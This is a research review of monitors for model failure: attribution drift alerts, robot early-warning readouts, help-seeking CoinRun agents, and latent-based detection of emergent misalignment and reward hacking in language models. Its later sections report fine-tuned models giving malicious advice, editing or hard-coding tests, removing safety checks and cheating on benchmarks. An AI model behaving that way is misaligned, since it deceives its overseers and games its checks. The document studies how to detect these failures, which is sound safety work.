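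Suppose a model adds two columns, and an input changes from (5, 5) to (8, 4) while the right answer stays at 10. The output rises from 10 to 12, so the squared error rises from 0 to 4. The ordinary attribution scores change by 3 for the first column and 1 for the second, which makes both changes look suspect. But with only the first change, the output would be 13 and the squared error 9, so the second change partly cancels the first. Averaged over both orders of making the changes, the first adds 6 to the error and the second removes 2, for a total of 4. Repairing only the second column would therefore raise the error from 4 to 9.

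To check such scores, Decker and colleagues devised a test called shift-faithfulness. They corrupted images, restored groups of pixels to their original values, and recorded how much the loss fell. Shift-faithfulness is the correlation between the drop in loss and the total score of the restored pixels. It should be high for a method that correctly identifies the harmful parts of a shift.

They compared their method with the absolute difference between ordinary Shapley values before and after the shift, which represents plain attribution monitoring. They tested a small neural network on 500 images from each of four collections, with eight kinds of corruption, including fog, spatter and changes in brightness. The ranges below cover all eight:

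| Images | Plain attribution difference | Decker and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 to 0.32 | 0.45 to 0.82 |
| Clothing | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Organ scans | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0.27 to 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.79 |

Except on the handwritten digits, the change in attribution was almost unrelated to which pixels caused the damage. Flagging features that had both shifted and received high attribution was little better, with a maximum of 0.31. These results concern only where the damage is within an image. The total attribution shift could still rise as a model gets worse, which would be useful for an alarm.

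In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to recognize spoken digits using only male voices, then tested it on groups with different shares of women. As the share of women rose, their method attributed more to the frequencies that distinguish male and female voices. Plain attribution monitoring did not detect the change.

The evidence is much weaker for tabular data, the main use of commercial monitors. The researchers replaced a quarter of the values in one column with the column's average and compared that column's score with the actual change in loss. Across four datasets and two kinds of model, the correlation for plain attribution monitoring ranged from −0.13 to 0.10. Their own method did better in most cases, but its correlation was 0.12 or lower in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model.

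The method also depends on the correct label staying the same after the shift. Decker and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the possible labels change by at most ε, the estimated loss is within 2ε of the true loss, where the largest possible loss is 1. A dirty camera lens satisfies this condition because the dirt doesn't change which digit was photographed.

A failing proxy is a harder case. In the two-feature example, the new input (1, −1) is equally far from (1, 1), whose right answer is positive, and (−1, −1), whose right answer is negative, so matching by distance gives no reason to choose one over the other. If the method chose the second, model B would count as right and model A as wrong. Someone would have to say which feature defines the goal, and attribution monitors are supposed to work without that information.

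### Attribution alerts in commercial services

Amazon and Google both sell attribution monitoring as part of their cloud services. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021) describe Amazon's version, SageMaker Model Monitor, which also tracks changes in data quality and bias. According to Amazon's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, a change in live data can cause attributions to drift, and customers can receive an alert when the drift passes a threshold.

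The monitor described in AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* averages SHAP values over many predictions and compares them with a baseline, using a ranking score called nDCG. The usual form of nDCG takes the columns in their new order of importance and adds up their baseline scores, dividing the score in position i by log₂(i + 1) so that the top positions count most. It then divides this sum by the same sum for the baseline order. If three columns have baseline scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, swapping the last two gives an nDCG of 0.98, and reversing the order gives 0.81.

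Like Dhayalkar's rank correlation, however, nDCG does not change if a model comes to depend almost entirely on one column while the columns' ranking stays the same. When Mougan and colleagues tested nDCG on the US income data, it correlated less closely with the growing share of a new group than their detector did, at 0.37 for a linear model and 0.81 for a tree-based one. In several experiments, nDCG leveled off after the new group reached 20% to 40% of the data.

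Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, show that a model's performance can deteriorate while its list of most important columns stays the same. They trained tree-based models on datasets about criminal defendants, credit applicants, crime rates and household spending, then added strong noise to the test data. They compared which columns were most important, and in what order, before and after adding the noise. In some cases, false positives rose sharply for protected groups with no change in the attributions.

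Part of this insensitivity comes from summarizing the Shapley values as a ranked list, rather than from the values themselves. If noise doubles every column's average score, the ranked list stays the same, but a detector that compares the scores would probably react. Zafar and colleagues recommend running several kinds of monitor together and auditing the model if any of them raises an alarm. This should catch more failures but would also produce more false alarms.

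Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes how customers can track the attributions of individual numerical and categorical columns. They can set a default threshold for how large a change triggers an alert, and different thresholds for particular columns. An example from Google Cloud uses values of 0.01 and 0.02. These thresholds have no fixed relation to accuracy, so customers would need labeled data from past failures to know which values are useful.

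The companies may now give these alerts lower priority than before. AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026, and does not plan to add features for existing ones. Google Cloud is moving the platform that includes its monitor into a product for AI agents.

### An experiment that measured lead time

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee*, point out that earlier studies of attribution monitors examined whether attributions change but not whether they change before the model fails. They measured the timing for models that classify graphs (networks of nodes and links, such as accounts and the payments between them).

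They expected attribution shifts to give early warning only if the model had a second pattern to rely on. In their synthetic graphs, either of two patterns of links is enough to identify a positive case. If the first pattern gradually disappears, the attributions of a model that can recognize both will move to the second while its outputs stay correct. The outputs become wrong only when the second pattern disappears too, so the lead time is the time between the shift in attributions and the wrong outputs.

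The model gives a set of possible labels for each graph, designed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. Szandala and Raczkowski counted the model as failing when the sets stopped meeting that target. This usually happens before accuracy falls, so it is a demanding test for an early warning. Their main monitor tracks how much attribution the originally important kinds of link have lost. They predicted the result for each kind of change in advance and ran each one 30 times, with graphs arriving in 130 steps:

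| Change to the graphs | Median lead in steps | Runs with a lead |
|---|---|---|
| First pattern thins out, then the second | 9 | 70% |
| First pattern's nodes disappear, then the second pattern | 13 | 93% |
| The same, with irrelevant new links added | 8 | 70% |
| First pattern's links move to new nodes | −14 | 7% |
| Both patterns collapse at once | −1 | 3% |
| Irrelevant new links only | No alarm | None |
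| More background links, which harm the model | No alarm | None |

A negative number means the alarm came after the failure. The researchers wanted no lead in one case and no alarm in another, and these two results are as informative as the positive ones. A sudden collapse left no time for a warning, as they had predicted. Harmless new links caused no alarm in any run, so the monitor was not simply detecting unfamiliar graphs. The only failed prediction was for links that moved to new nodes, where the first monitor gave no lead. A second monitor, which tracks how attribution is divided among kinds of link, did give one, but the researchers added it after seeing the first one fail.

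The models' training strongly affected the lead. The researchers deleted the first pattern from ordinary graphs and measured each model's accuracy. Eighteen of the 30 models stayed above 96%, which suggests that they had learned to use the backup. When the first pattern thinned out, these models had a median lead of 20.5 steps, compared with −3.5 for the other 12. Developers could run this check before deployment, but only if they know which pattern is likely to disappear.

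A monitor that only compared the number of links per node gave earlier warning than attribution. When the researchers set every monitor's threshold so that harmless changes caused no alarms, its median lead across the different changes was 8 steps, compared with 3 for the main attribution monitor. It also detected the harmful background links. At the default threshold, however, it reacted to harmless changes in 87% of runs. Attribution was useful in this experiment mainly because it did not react to changes the model did not depend on.

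The results partly held up on real data. When the researchers added a gradual change to networks of real transactions, the attribution monitor raised an alarm in all 15 runs, a median of 27 steps before the failure, and it raised no false alarms in 15 runs without a change. But no monitor gave a warning before the abrupt shutdown of a real market.

Attribution might warn of a failing proxy when the proxy serves as a backup. Suppose a model relies mainly on the intended feature but has also learned a proxy. If the intended feature gradually becomes harder to detect, attribution should shift to the proxy while the outputs are still right, giving an operator time to react before the proxy fails too. A model that relied on the proxy from the beginning would give no such warning. In CoinRun, the end wall is just as visible after the coin moves, so the value estimate should keep depending on the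 wall.

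## Agents in unfamiliar situations: warning signals that do not use attribution

In the graph experiment, a simple count of links gave earlier warning than attribution did. Two easily computed signals could likewise give earlier warning of goal misgeneralization than attribution does. One is how unsure an agent is about its next action, and the other is how unusual its surroundings look. Researchers have tested both on CoinRun agents that run to the end of the level and ignore the coin.

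### An agent that can ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in a random place. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins and let it ask for help, in which case the expert chose its action for one time step. The researchers compared methods for deciding when to ask by matching the share of time steps on which the agent asked. They did not subtract a penalty for asking, since a supervisor's time is worth more in some settings than in others.

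Five of the triggers used the agent's action probabilities. For example, the agent might ask whenever its most likely action had a probability below some threshold. The thresholds came from ordinary levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile would make the agent ask on 20% of ordinary time steps. On the levels with moved coins, the agent asked at almost exactly the same rate, which suggests that moving the coin hardly affected its overall confidence.

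The agent did better with each of the five triggers than without help, and the triggers performed about equally well. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin.

The researchers also tried a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, a network that learns to map ordinary frames close to a single point. A frame's distance from that point measures how unusual it is. One version used the raw image and did only slightly better than the action-based triggers, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. Another used the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer and did clearly better.

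Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at each time step, beat all the action-based triggers and roughly matched the novelty detectors. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent passes the coin. The better novelty detector also spread out its requests, and Trinh and colleagues found no link between those requests and the appearance of a misplaced coin. Its good results are therefore not evidence that it detected the problem.

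Two more triggers were trained directly on levels with moved coins to see whether a better trigger was possible. Developers could not normally do this, but the results suggest an upper limit. Both triggers did far better than every other method. The one that saw the raw image asked on 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which saw only the first agent's internal activity, asked on 6.1% of time steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

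Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal activity does not represent the coin. This may vary between agents and layers, since Hilton's team found features that responded to coins partway through their network. But if an agent's output doesn't depend on the coin, a faithful attribution score for the coin will not change when the coin moves.

### Confident about the wrong goal

Action probabilities measure how strongly an agent favors one action over the others, not whether it has the right goal. Suppose an agent moves right with probability 0.9 on some frame. If its policy ignores coins, that probability is still 0.9 when a coin appears overhead, so the coin does not trigger a request for help. The probabilities may spread more evenly across actions at the wall, because the level always ended there in training.

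An agent that considered both the coin and the wall possible goals would be unsure what to do when they lay in different directions. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* therefore proposes designing agents to be uncertain about their objective, which would give them a reason to ask for help.

Robots can also fail consistently. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that detects erratic failures from statistical changes in a robot's actions. A separate vision-language model detects when a robot consistently does something that won't accomplish its task, by evaluating the robot's progress from images. Goal misgeneralization is more like this second kind of failure, and detecting it this way requires information about the intended task.

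### A simple heuristic does better than novelty detectors

Plaut also reports on a follow-up study, led by Pavel Czempin, in which the expert takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. A Deep SVDD novelty detector and an ensemble method did not beat a baseline that asks at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were a threshold on the highest action probability and a heuristic that asks with a small fixed probability at each time step.

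Under this heuristic, an agent's chance of asking depends only on how long it plays. If the probability is 0.5% per step, an agent that finishes in 100 steps has a 39% chance of asking, and one that is still playing after 1,000 steps has a 99% chance. Agents that miss the coin tend to play for longer, so they ask more often.

The action threshold had done worse than random asking in the first study. It may have done better here because an expert with full control can go back for the coin, so the agent can still succeed if it asks for help only at the wall. If so, both methods work by correcting the agent's mistake after it happens. Plaut points out that the heuristic works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and suggests a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent.

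Novelty detectors are also weak outside the moved-coin tests. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to use an expert in 19 environments, including games, grid puzzles and simulated robot tasks. In this study, using the expert did reduce the agent's reward, by amounts up to a level where leaving everything to the expert would bring a total reward of about zero. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Methods based on action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, a novelty detector, in ten environments. Many of the environments test whether skills carry over to harder levels or new objects, so the results are mostly about lack of skill, not wrong goals.

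### Detecting novelty is different from detecting a wrong goal

Plaut suspects that a small yellow coin in a new place is too subtle a change for existing detectors, which researchers mostly developed for image classification. A more sensitive detector would not fully solve the problem, because a novelty score measures how much a situation differs from training, while the harm depends on whether the proxy and the intended goal now require different actions. In CoinRun, a new background changes most of the picture, but only moving the coin, which changes a few pixels, makes the two goals require different actions.

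Novelty detection can still be useful alongside a method that detects harm. MATS, an AI safety research program, describes a study of guard models, which flag unsafe behavior by language models. Adding two novelty detectors to a guard model raised the share of unsafe cases caught from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than the researchers got from using a guard model with 20 times more parameters. The combination still relied on the guard model to distinguish unsafe behavior from safe behavior, and it missed more than half of the unsafe cases.

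### Reading a robot's internal activity before it fails

Another approach is to use recorded failures to learn what an agent's internal activity looks like shortly before it fails. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tried this with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They ran it on five simulated tasks, with 100 attempts under each condition. Most of the failures they describe look like failures of skill, but one category, gripping the wrong object, could also come from a wrong goal.

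They define an early warning as a score associated with the steps in a fixed window before a logged failure. The log records the first time the robot grips the wrong object, drops something or stops making progress. If none of these happens, the failure time is when the attempt times out. This standard is weaker than requiring a warning before the first wrong output. For instance, a stall is logged only after 25 steps with almost no progress, so the 15-step window before the logged failure falls entirely within the stall.

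The researchers recorded the activity h of one layer at each step and fitted a linear readout, which gives the score

σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They fitted it to separate steps close to a failure from steps long before one and steps in successful attempts. For comparison, they measured action disagreement by making small random changes to an image and recording how much the robot's chosen actions varied.

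Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. The readout was fitted on these occluded attempts, then used to rank the steps within failed attempts. The table gives the AUC for each signal, where 0.5 is chance. The mean difference is a simpler readout based on the average difference between failed and successful attempts.

| Signal | Occlusion | Camera jitter |
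|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Mean difference | 0.654 | 0.635 |
| Action disagreement | 0.496 | Not reported |

The researchers tested the readouts on images shifted by camera jitter, without refitting them. The linear readout lost most of its advantage over the mean difference, so much of what it had learned was probably specific to the occluded attempts. A third test changed the colors, but the robot never failed, so the test could not measure detection. This is strange because the robot failed in 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images, and it raises some doubt about the comparison between conditions.

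The linear readout also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt with unaltered images. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot often failed even with those images. In a trial with occlusion in which the robot paused at each warning, the lead time was 182 steps, but the readout raised about ten warnings per attempt. It had learned to recognize only the last 20 steps before a failure, so the long lead time is probably a result of how often it raised warnings.

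### What else the readout might have recognized

The readout might have detected only the black rectangle. Mahato and Ren partly ruled this out by ranking steps within failed occluded attempts, where the rectangle was present throughout. The jitter result also suggests that the readout responded to more than the rectangle. But it might have tracked general image quality or how far the attempt had progressed. If failures tend to be logged late in an attempt, elapsed time alone would rank the steps near them above earlier ones.

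The study did not control for familiar starting positions. The attempts used to fit and test the readout had the same tasks, object layouts and random seed, so the readout could have predicted failure by matching a situation to one that ended badly in the fitting data. Splitting the data by attempt would not help, because a second attempt from the same start can closely repeat the first. The researchers recommend testing on starting positions or seeds that were not used to fit the readout.

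Neighboring frames cause a similar problem because they are nearly identical. The researchers left out the steps between the failure window and the much earlier steps they used as negative examples. This made the labels clearer, but the remaining frames were still not independent. The researchers recommend keeping each attempt entirely in the fitting data or the test data, and calculating uncertainty from whole attempts.

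Results from other robot monitors show why such precautions matter. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors given only the first quarter of an attempt. On OpenVLA, the best detector based on internal activity scored 0.809 on tasks it had trained on but 0.679 on new ones. The paper's own detector, which uses the size of the robot's movements, how much they change between steps, the elapsed time and the task description, scored 0.763 on trained tasks and 0.738 on new ones. It predicted whether an attempt would fail, not which steps came just before the failure, but its results show that action disagreement was too weak a baseline to represent all the information in a robot's actions.

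*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) builds an alarm from sparse autoencoder latents with names such as "gripper near bowl". The alarm is linear, so its score divides exactly among the latents, much like an attribution. If the latent for closing the gripper is active while the "gripper near bowl" latent is not, the alarm flags a decision to close too early. On one robot model it scored 0.991, against 0.988 for an alarm based on all the internal activity, and raised half as many false alarms. From failed attempts, however, the training data included only frames from the onset of failure onward, so the alarm mainly detects failures already under way.

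### A fair test for attribution

None of these studies used input attribution as the warning signal, but together they suggest how to test it. A test would first need failures that begin at a known time. The cheese mazes have no loops, so the agent's first step off the only route to the cheese is clearly a mistake. In CoinRun, the failure could begin when the agent passes the coin without touching it. Only alarms raised before the failure begins would count as early.

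If the environment changes gradually, warning signs could appear before a frozen model fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a maze generator that places the cheese within a square region around its usual corner, with sides from 1 to 13 cells long. Researchers could enlarge the region little by little and see whether attribution shifts while the agent still finds the cheese. They could also use these mazes as a probe set for comparing checkpoints.

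The test also needs harmless changes that are as visible as the harmful ones. In CoinRun, the levels might include:

| Change | How unusual the picture is | Likely result | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin moves to the middle | Slightly | Agent pursues the wrong goal | Alarm |
| A decoration the size of the coin moves equally far | Slightly | Agent succeeds | No alarm |
| The whole background changes | Very | Agent succeeds | No alarm |
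| Some gaps become too wide to jump | Slightly | Agent lacks the skill | No alarm about its goal |

A novelty detector would not easily distinguish the first two rows, and a general failure detector would fail to distinguish the first from the last. Researchers would have to confirm the likely results by running the agent. Mahato and Ren used the same nominal strength of 0.35 for all their image changes, but occlusion caused many failures and the color change caused none, so changes of the same nominal strength can have different effects.

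Researchers should choose the attribution method, baseline input and alarm threshold using some kinds of change, then test them on other kinds. The test should use new level layouts and agents trained with new random seeds, and frames from the same level should not be split between tuning and testing. Researchers could also test on the agents that Brown and Young trained, because those agents' choices between many pairs of objects are already known.

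Finally, attribution should be compared with action probabilities, a novelty detector, a clock and random requests. Each method's threshold could be set to give false alarms on 5% of harmless levels. With 200 such levels, the margin of error on that rate would be about three percentage points. The methods could then be compared by how many failures each catches before they begin, and how far in advance. The image-based trigger that Trinh and colleagues trained on moved coins would give a rough upper limit, and random requests would give a minimum that attribution has to beat.

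## Language models: changes in internal features after fine-tuning

Researchers who study misbehavior in large language models mostly measure features inside the model, as the robot alarm built from named latents does, and rarely score the individual words of a prompt. Many compare a model before and after fine-tuning has made its behavior worse, so their results bear directly on whether an internal change can come before bad outputs.

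### Why researchers moved from words to latents

Scores for words are hard to combine across prompts. Suppose "money" scores 0.4 in a request for business ideas, and "oil" scores 0.3 in a question about a kitchen fire. Averaging these scores would be meaningless because neither word appears in the other prompt. A sparse autoencoder latent is a direction in the model's internal activity, so researchers can measure the same latent at every token of both prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, cite this as an advantage over scoring raw inputs, since averaging over tokens and prompts reduces noise from particular wording.

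Latents also make it easier to compare two models. If a latent's average activation on a probe set rises from 0.2 to 0.9 after fine-tuning, and the texts that activate it most are about fraud, researchers have a specific idea of what changed. Input attribution scores would show at most that different words now mattered.

However, a latent's activation is not an attribution score, because a latent can be highly active without affecting what the model writes.

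### Two related failures

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The other failure is reward hacking, for example when a model earns its reward by editing the tests that check a program instead of fixing the program.

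Emergent misalignment and reward hacking differ from goal misgeneralization, in which the training reward is correct. The examples that produce emergent misalignment are usually wrong on purpose, and reward hacking exploits a flaw in the reward. In all three, a capable model does something its designers did not want, so methods that detect one may help with the others. But an internal signal of emergent misalignment might only reflect the bad training examples, and a model that misgeneralizes its goal may never have seen any.

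### How OpenAI compared models before and after fine-tuning

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions and answers. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they made one set with correct answers, one with obviously wrong answers and one with subtly wrong ones. They also used secure and insecure code. They then asked each model 44 other questions and used a grading model to check the answers for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Every set of wrong answers produced some broad misalignment, and the correct sets did not.

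To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the activity of GPT-4o's middle layer. They used the version of the model that had only learned to predict text, and applied the same autoencoder to the later versions. Their comparison had four steps:

1. They measured each latent's average activation on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning.
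2. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the models by adding a latent's direction to the original model's activity or subtracting it from a misaligned model's. They looked for latents that caused misaligned answers when added and reduced them when subtracted.
4. They read the texts that activated the remaining latents most strongly, and named the latents accordingly.

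This left ten latents. The one with the strongest effect, latent 10, responded to quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others responded to sarcasm. The increase in latent 10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and the latents changed so consistently that one question was enough to tell the models apart.

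The researchers chose the latent partly for its increase in some of the same misaligned models, which makes the perfect separation less impressive. The steering results are stronger evidence. Adding latent 10 to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, so the latent can affect behavior and is not just a by-product of fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character while it learns to predict text. In their account, training on wrong advice strengthens the model's imitation of a malicious character, because that character is likely to give such advice, and the character's other behaviors then become more likely too. Some reasoning models that the team rewarded for insecure code wrote about a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron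 Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the individual neurons of original and fine-tuned models and also concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions from earlier training.

### The latent rose while measured misbehavior was zero

Wang and colleagues next varied how many of the 6,000 examples were bad. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice answers were wrong, and when 75% of the code answers were insecure. But latent 10 had already become substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still 0%. The internal signal therefore appeared with 300 bad examples, compared with 1,500 or 4,500 for visible misbehavior. Based on such results, the team proposed using similar methods to build an "early warning system" for unexpected misalignment.

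The experiment fine-tuned a separate model for each share of bad examples and compared the finished models, so it did not measure lead time. The model with 5% bad examples did not misbehave in the test. An alarm for that model would be an early warning if its developers were about to add more bad data, but otherwise a false alarm by the test's standard. The latent might also have measured exposure to bad examples without indicating whether the model would ever act on them.

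A score of 0% doesn't prove that a model never misbehaves. If a model gives ten answers to each of 44 questions and none is bad, its true rate of bad answers could still be as high as 0.7%, with 95% confidence. A steady change inside the model could therefore go undetected for some time. Suppose the log-odds of a bad answer start at −9 and increase by 3 with each equal step in the latent's activation. The probability then rises from about 0.01% to 0.25% and then to 4.7%. After the first step, the 440 answers would contain about one bad answer on average, and none about a third of the time. After the second, they would contain about 21.

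Developers can also look for such rare behavior without measuring latents. EleutherAI's *Reward Hacking Indicators* describes a way to test whether a model's tendency to cheat is rising before anyone has seen it cheat. The researchers start the model's reasoning with text that encourages cheating, observe how often it then cheats, and correct for how rarely the model would write that text unprompted. If a model would begin reasoning that way once in 100,000 attempts and then cheat half the time, the probability that it cheats this way is 1 in 200,000. The estimate depends on finding reasoning that the model could plausibly produce by itself.

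### Where the persona latent helped and where it failed

The researchers also tested the latent on reward hacking, which goes somewhat beyond the behavior they had chosen it for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated by changing, skipping or hard-coding the tests. The model still scored 0% on the 44 questions. However, latent 10 was more active in it than in a model trained on honest answers, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

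Other tests then showed that the cheating model had become worse in ways the main score did not capture. It was more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool it did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective. The latent had indicated a real problem, but a wider set of behavioral tests also detected it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also supports measuring several behaviors separately. Across eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, deception increased with particular consistency, while other changes varied a lot.

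Latent 10 was much less useful when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on material written by people. Some of those models gave misaligned answers while the latent stayed nearly inactive, so a monitor that tracked only latent 10 would have missed them. One of these models, trained on harmless Python functions, gave misaligned answers 2% of the time and incoherent answers 8% of the time. This case resembles goal misgeneralization in that nothing was wrong with the training examples. But the incoherence suggests a loss of skill, and the researchers believe the cause was different from that of emergent misalignment.

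A warning system for unknown failures could not rely on questions already known to reveal them. To see how much their method depended on the 44 questions, the researchers repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. Latent 10 and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that had increased most. Someone reading those 100 might have noticed them, but the researchers still needed the questions for the steering tests that showed which latents caused the misbehavior.

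Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the bad behavior was, and a grading model could detect it from few samples. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the misaligned latents were likely to be among the largest changes, and the original sparse autoencoder still suited the fine-tuned model. Longer or broader training would change many things at once and might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn a shared set of latents from two models.

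### How early the alarms come

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) did measure lead time between checkpoints. Its monitor raised an alarm when it predicted that misalignment had passed 6%. Lead time was the number of training steps from the first alarm to the first checkpoint where measured misalignment passed 6%. Of the 36 runs that the researchers kept for testing, 24 had both an alarm and a crossing:

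| When the alarm came | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| After the crossing | 4 |

The monitor mostly detected the change as it happened. Its alarms came an average of 0.4 steps before misalignment passed 6%, with a median of zero and a range from 20 steps early to 10 steps late. Its false-positive rate was only 2%, and all of its false positives came before misalignment passed 6% in the same run. By the stricter standard of warning before the first wrong output, even an alarm at the 6% crossing would probably be late, because a model can give some misaligned answers before reaching that rate.

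Frequent tests of the model's answers may be enough to catch this kind of failure. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested checkpoints throughout 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code. In runs that became misaligned, the models had acquired an average of 93% of the coding skill before misalignment appeared. Developers could therefore return to the last good checkpoint and lose little of that skill, without looking inside the model. However, they would need questions that reveal the misbehavior, and they would not have such questions for a proxy goal they did not suspect.

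*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on whether emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. Narrow fine-tuning produced misalignment in its experiments, but seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected the result. The size of the gradients or the direction of the weight updates sometimes changed, but these changes did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior. Such measures are cruder than latents with a tested effect on behavior, so the result does not contradict Wang and colleagues' steering experiments. It does suggest that developers should not expect every internal measure to change when behavior does.

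### Attribution applied to latents

A latent that becomes more active after fine-tuning may not cause the bad behavior. It might instead respond to the new subject matter or a change in style. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who worked on the persona study, therefore ranked latents by attribution. Their method needs only one model, which must sometimes behave badly and sometimes well.

For a prompt and a completion C (the text the model writes in response), let aₜ be the activity of a middle layer at token t of the prompt. Let dᵢ be the direction of latent i, and ā the average activity over many other prompts. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to C. The direct way to measure a latent's effect is to replace its part of the activity with the average value and see how much L increases. That takes a separate run for each of about two million latents, so the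 researchers use a first-order approximation:

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here gₜ is the gradient of L with respect to aₜ. The first factor measures how much the latent can lower the loss and so make C more likely. The second measures how far the latent is above its average on this prompt. This is gradient×input with an average baseline, applied partway through the model.

For example, suppose a latent is 2 units above its average and the gradient of the loss along its direction is −0.5. Its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Returning the latent to its average would increase the loss by about 1, reducing the completion's probability to about 37% of its original value. The approximation is good only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the two activity levels. If it varies, Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest refinements such as integrated gradients.

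They then subtract the score for a good completion from the score for a bad completion of the same prompt. The activity at the prompt's tokens is the same in both cases, because the model processes the prompt before it writes anything. The difference therefore comes entirely from the gradients:

| Latent, 2 units above average | Gradient, bad completion | Gradient, good completion | Difference in attribution |
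|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to medical topics | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Responds to outrage | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2 |

The medical latent makes both completions more likely, so its effect cancels out in the difference between them. The outrage latent makes only the bad completion more likely, so its effect remains. Averaging these differences over many pairs of completions gives the final ranking.

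The researchers tested this on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and become broadly misaligned, and the other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They collected 35 pairs of completions from the first and 148 from the second. In each case they compared the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference to the 100 with the largest activation difference between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer a model toward or away from the bad behavior, and their average effect was larger.

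The same latent ranked first in both cases. It responded to emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it produced aggressive, exaggerated text. Adding it to an aligned model increased misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable agreement by 40% in the second. Someone comparing the two kinds of bad completion would probably not have guessed that they shared a cause.

This is good evidence that attribution can help find causes, but the method can't warn of a new failure in advance because it needs bad completions to analyze. The researchers recommend using completions that the model itself wrote, and a model like the one with 5% bad examples, which scored 0% for misalignment, might not write any bad ones. The simpler method of comparing activations still worked on that model. Developers could use attribution to find the harmful latents in one model and then monitor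 them in later models, but this would only warn of failures with similar causes.

### Activation probes for reward hacking

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the linear probe as the standard baseline for monitoring a model's internal activity. The probe is simpler than either method above and works like Mahato and Ren's readout of robot failures. Researchers fit it to labeled examples of the behavior they want to detect.

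In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire applied probes to three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. On three common benchmarks for AI agents, the models cheated in 50% to 96% of attempts, for example by reasoning about hidden tests or copying solutions from memory. Goodfire found an internal direction that accompanied cheating by subtracting the models' average activity on one set of simple coding examples from that on another. The direction seems to represent something more general than a style of code, because the ordinary web texts that activated it most strongly included one about computers designed to do well on speed tests and one about an AI system that hid information to cheat.

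According to Goodfire, the probes detected cheating that chain-of-thought monitors had missed, and they generalized well beyond their training data. Goodfire presents them mainly as real-time monitors that could pause an agent while it is cheating. This could prevent harm, but only after the cheating has begun. The probes could warn developers earlier if used during training, by identifying faulty tasks that encourage cheating before the model trains on them further.

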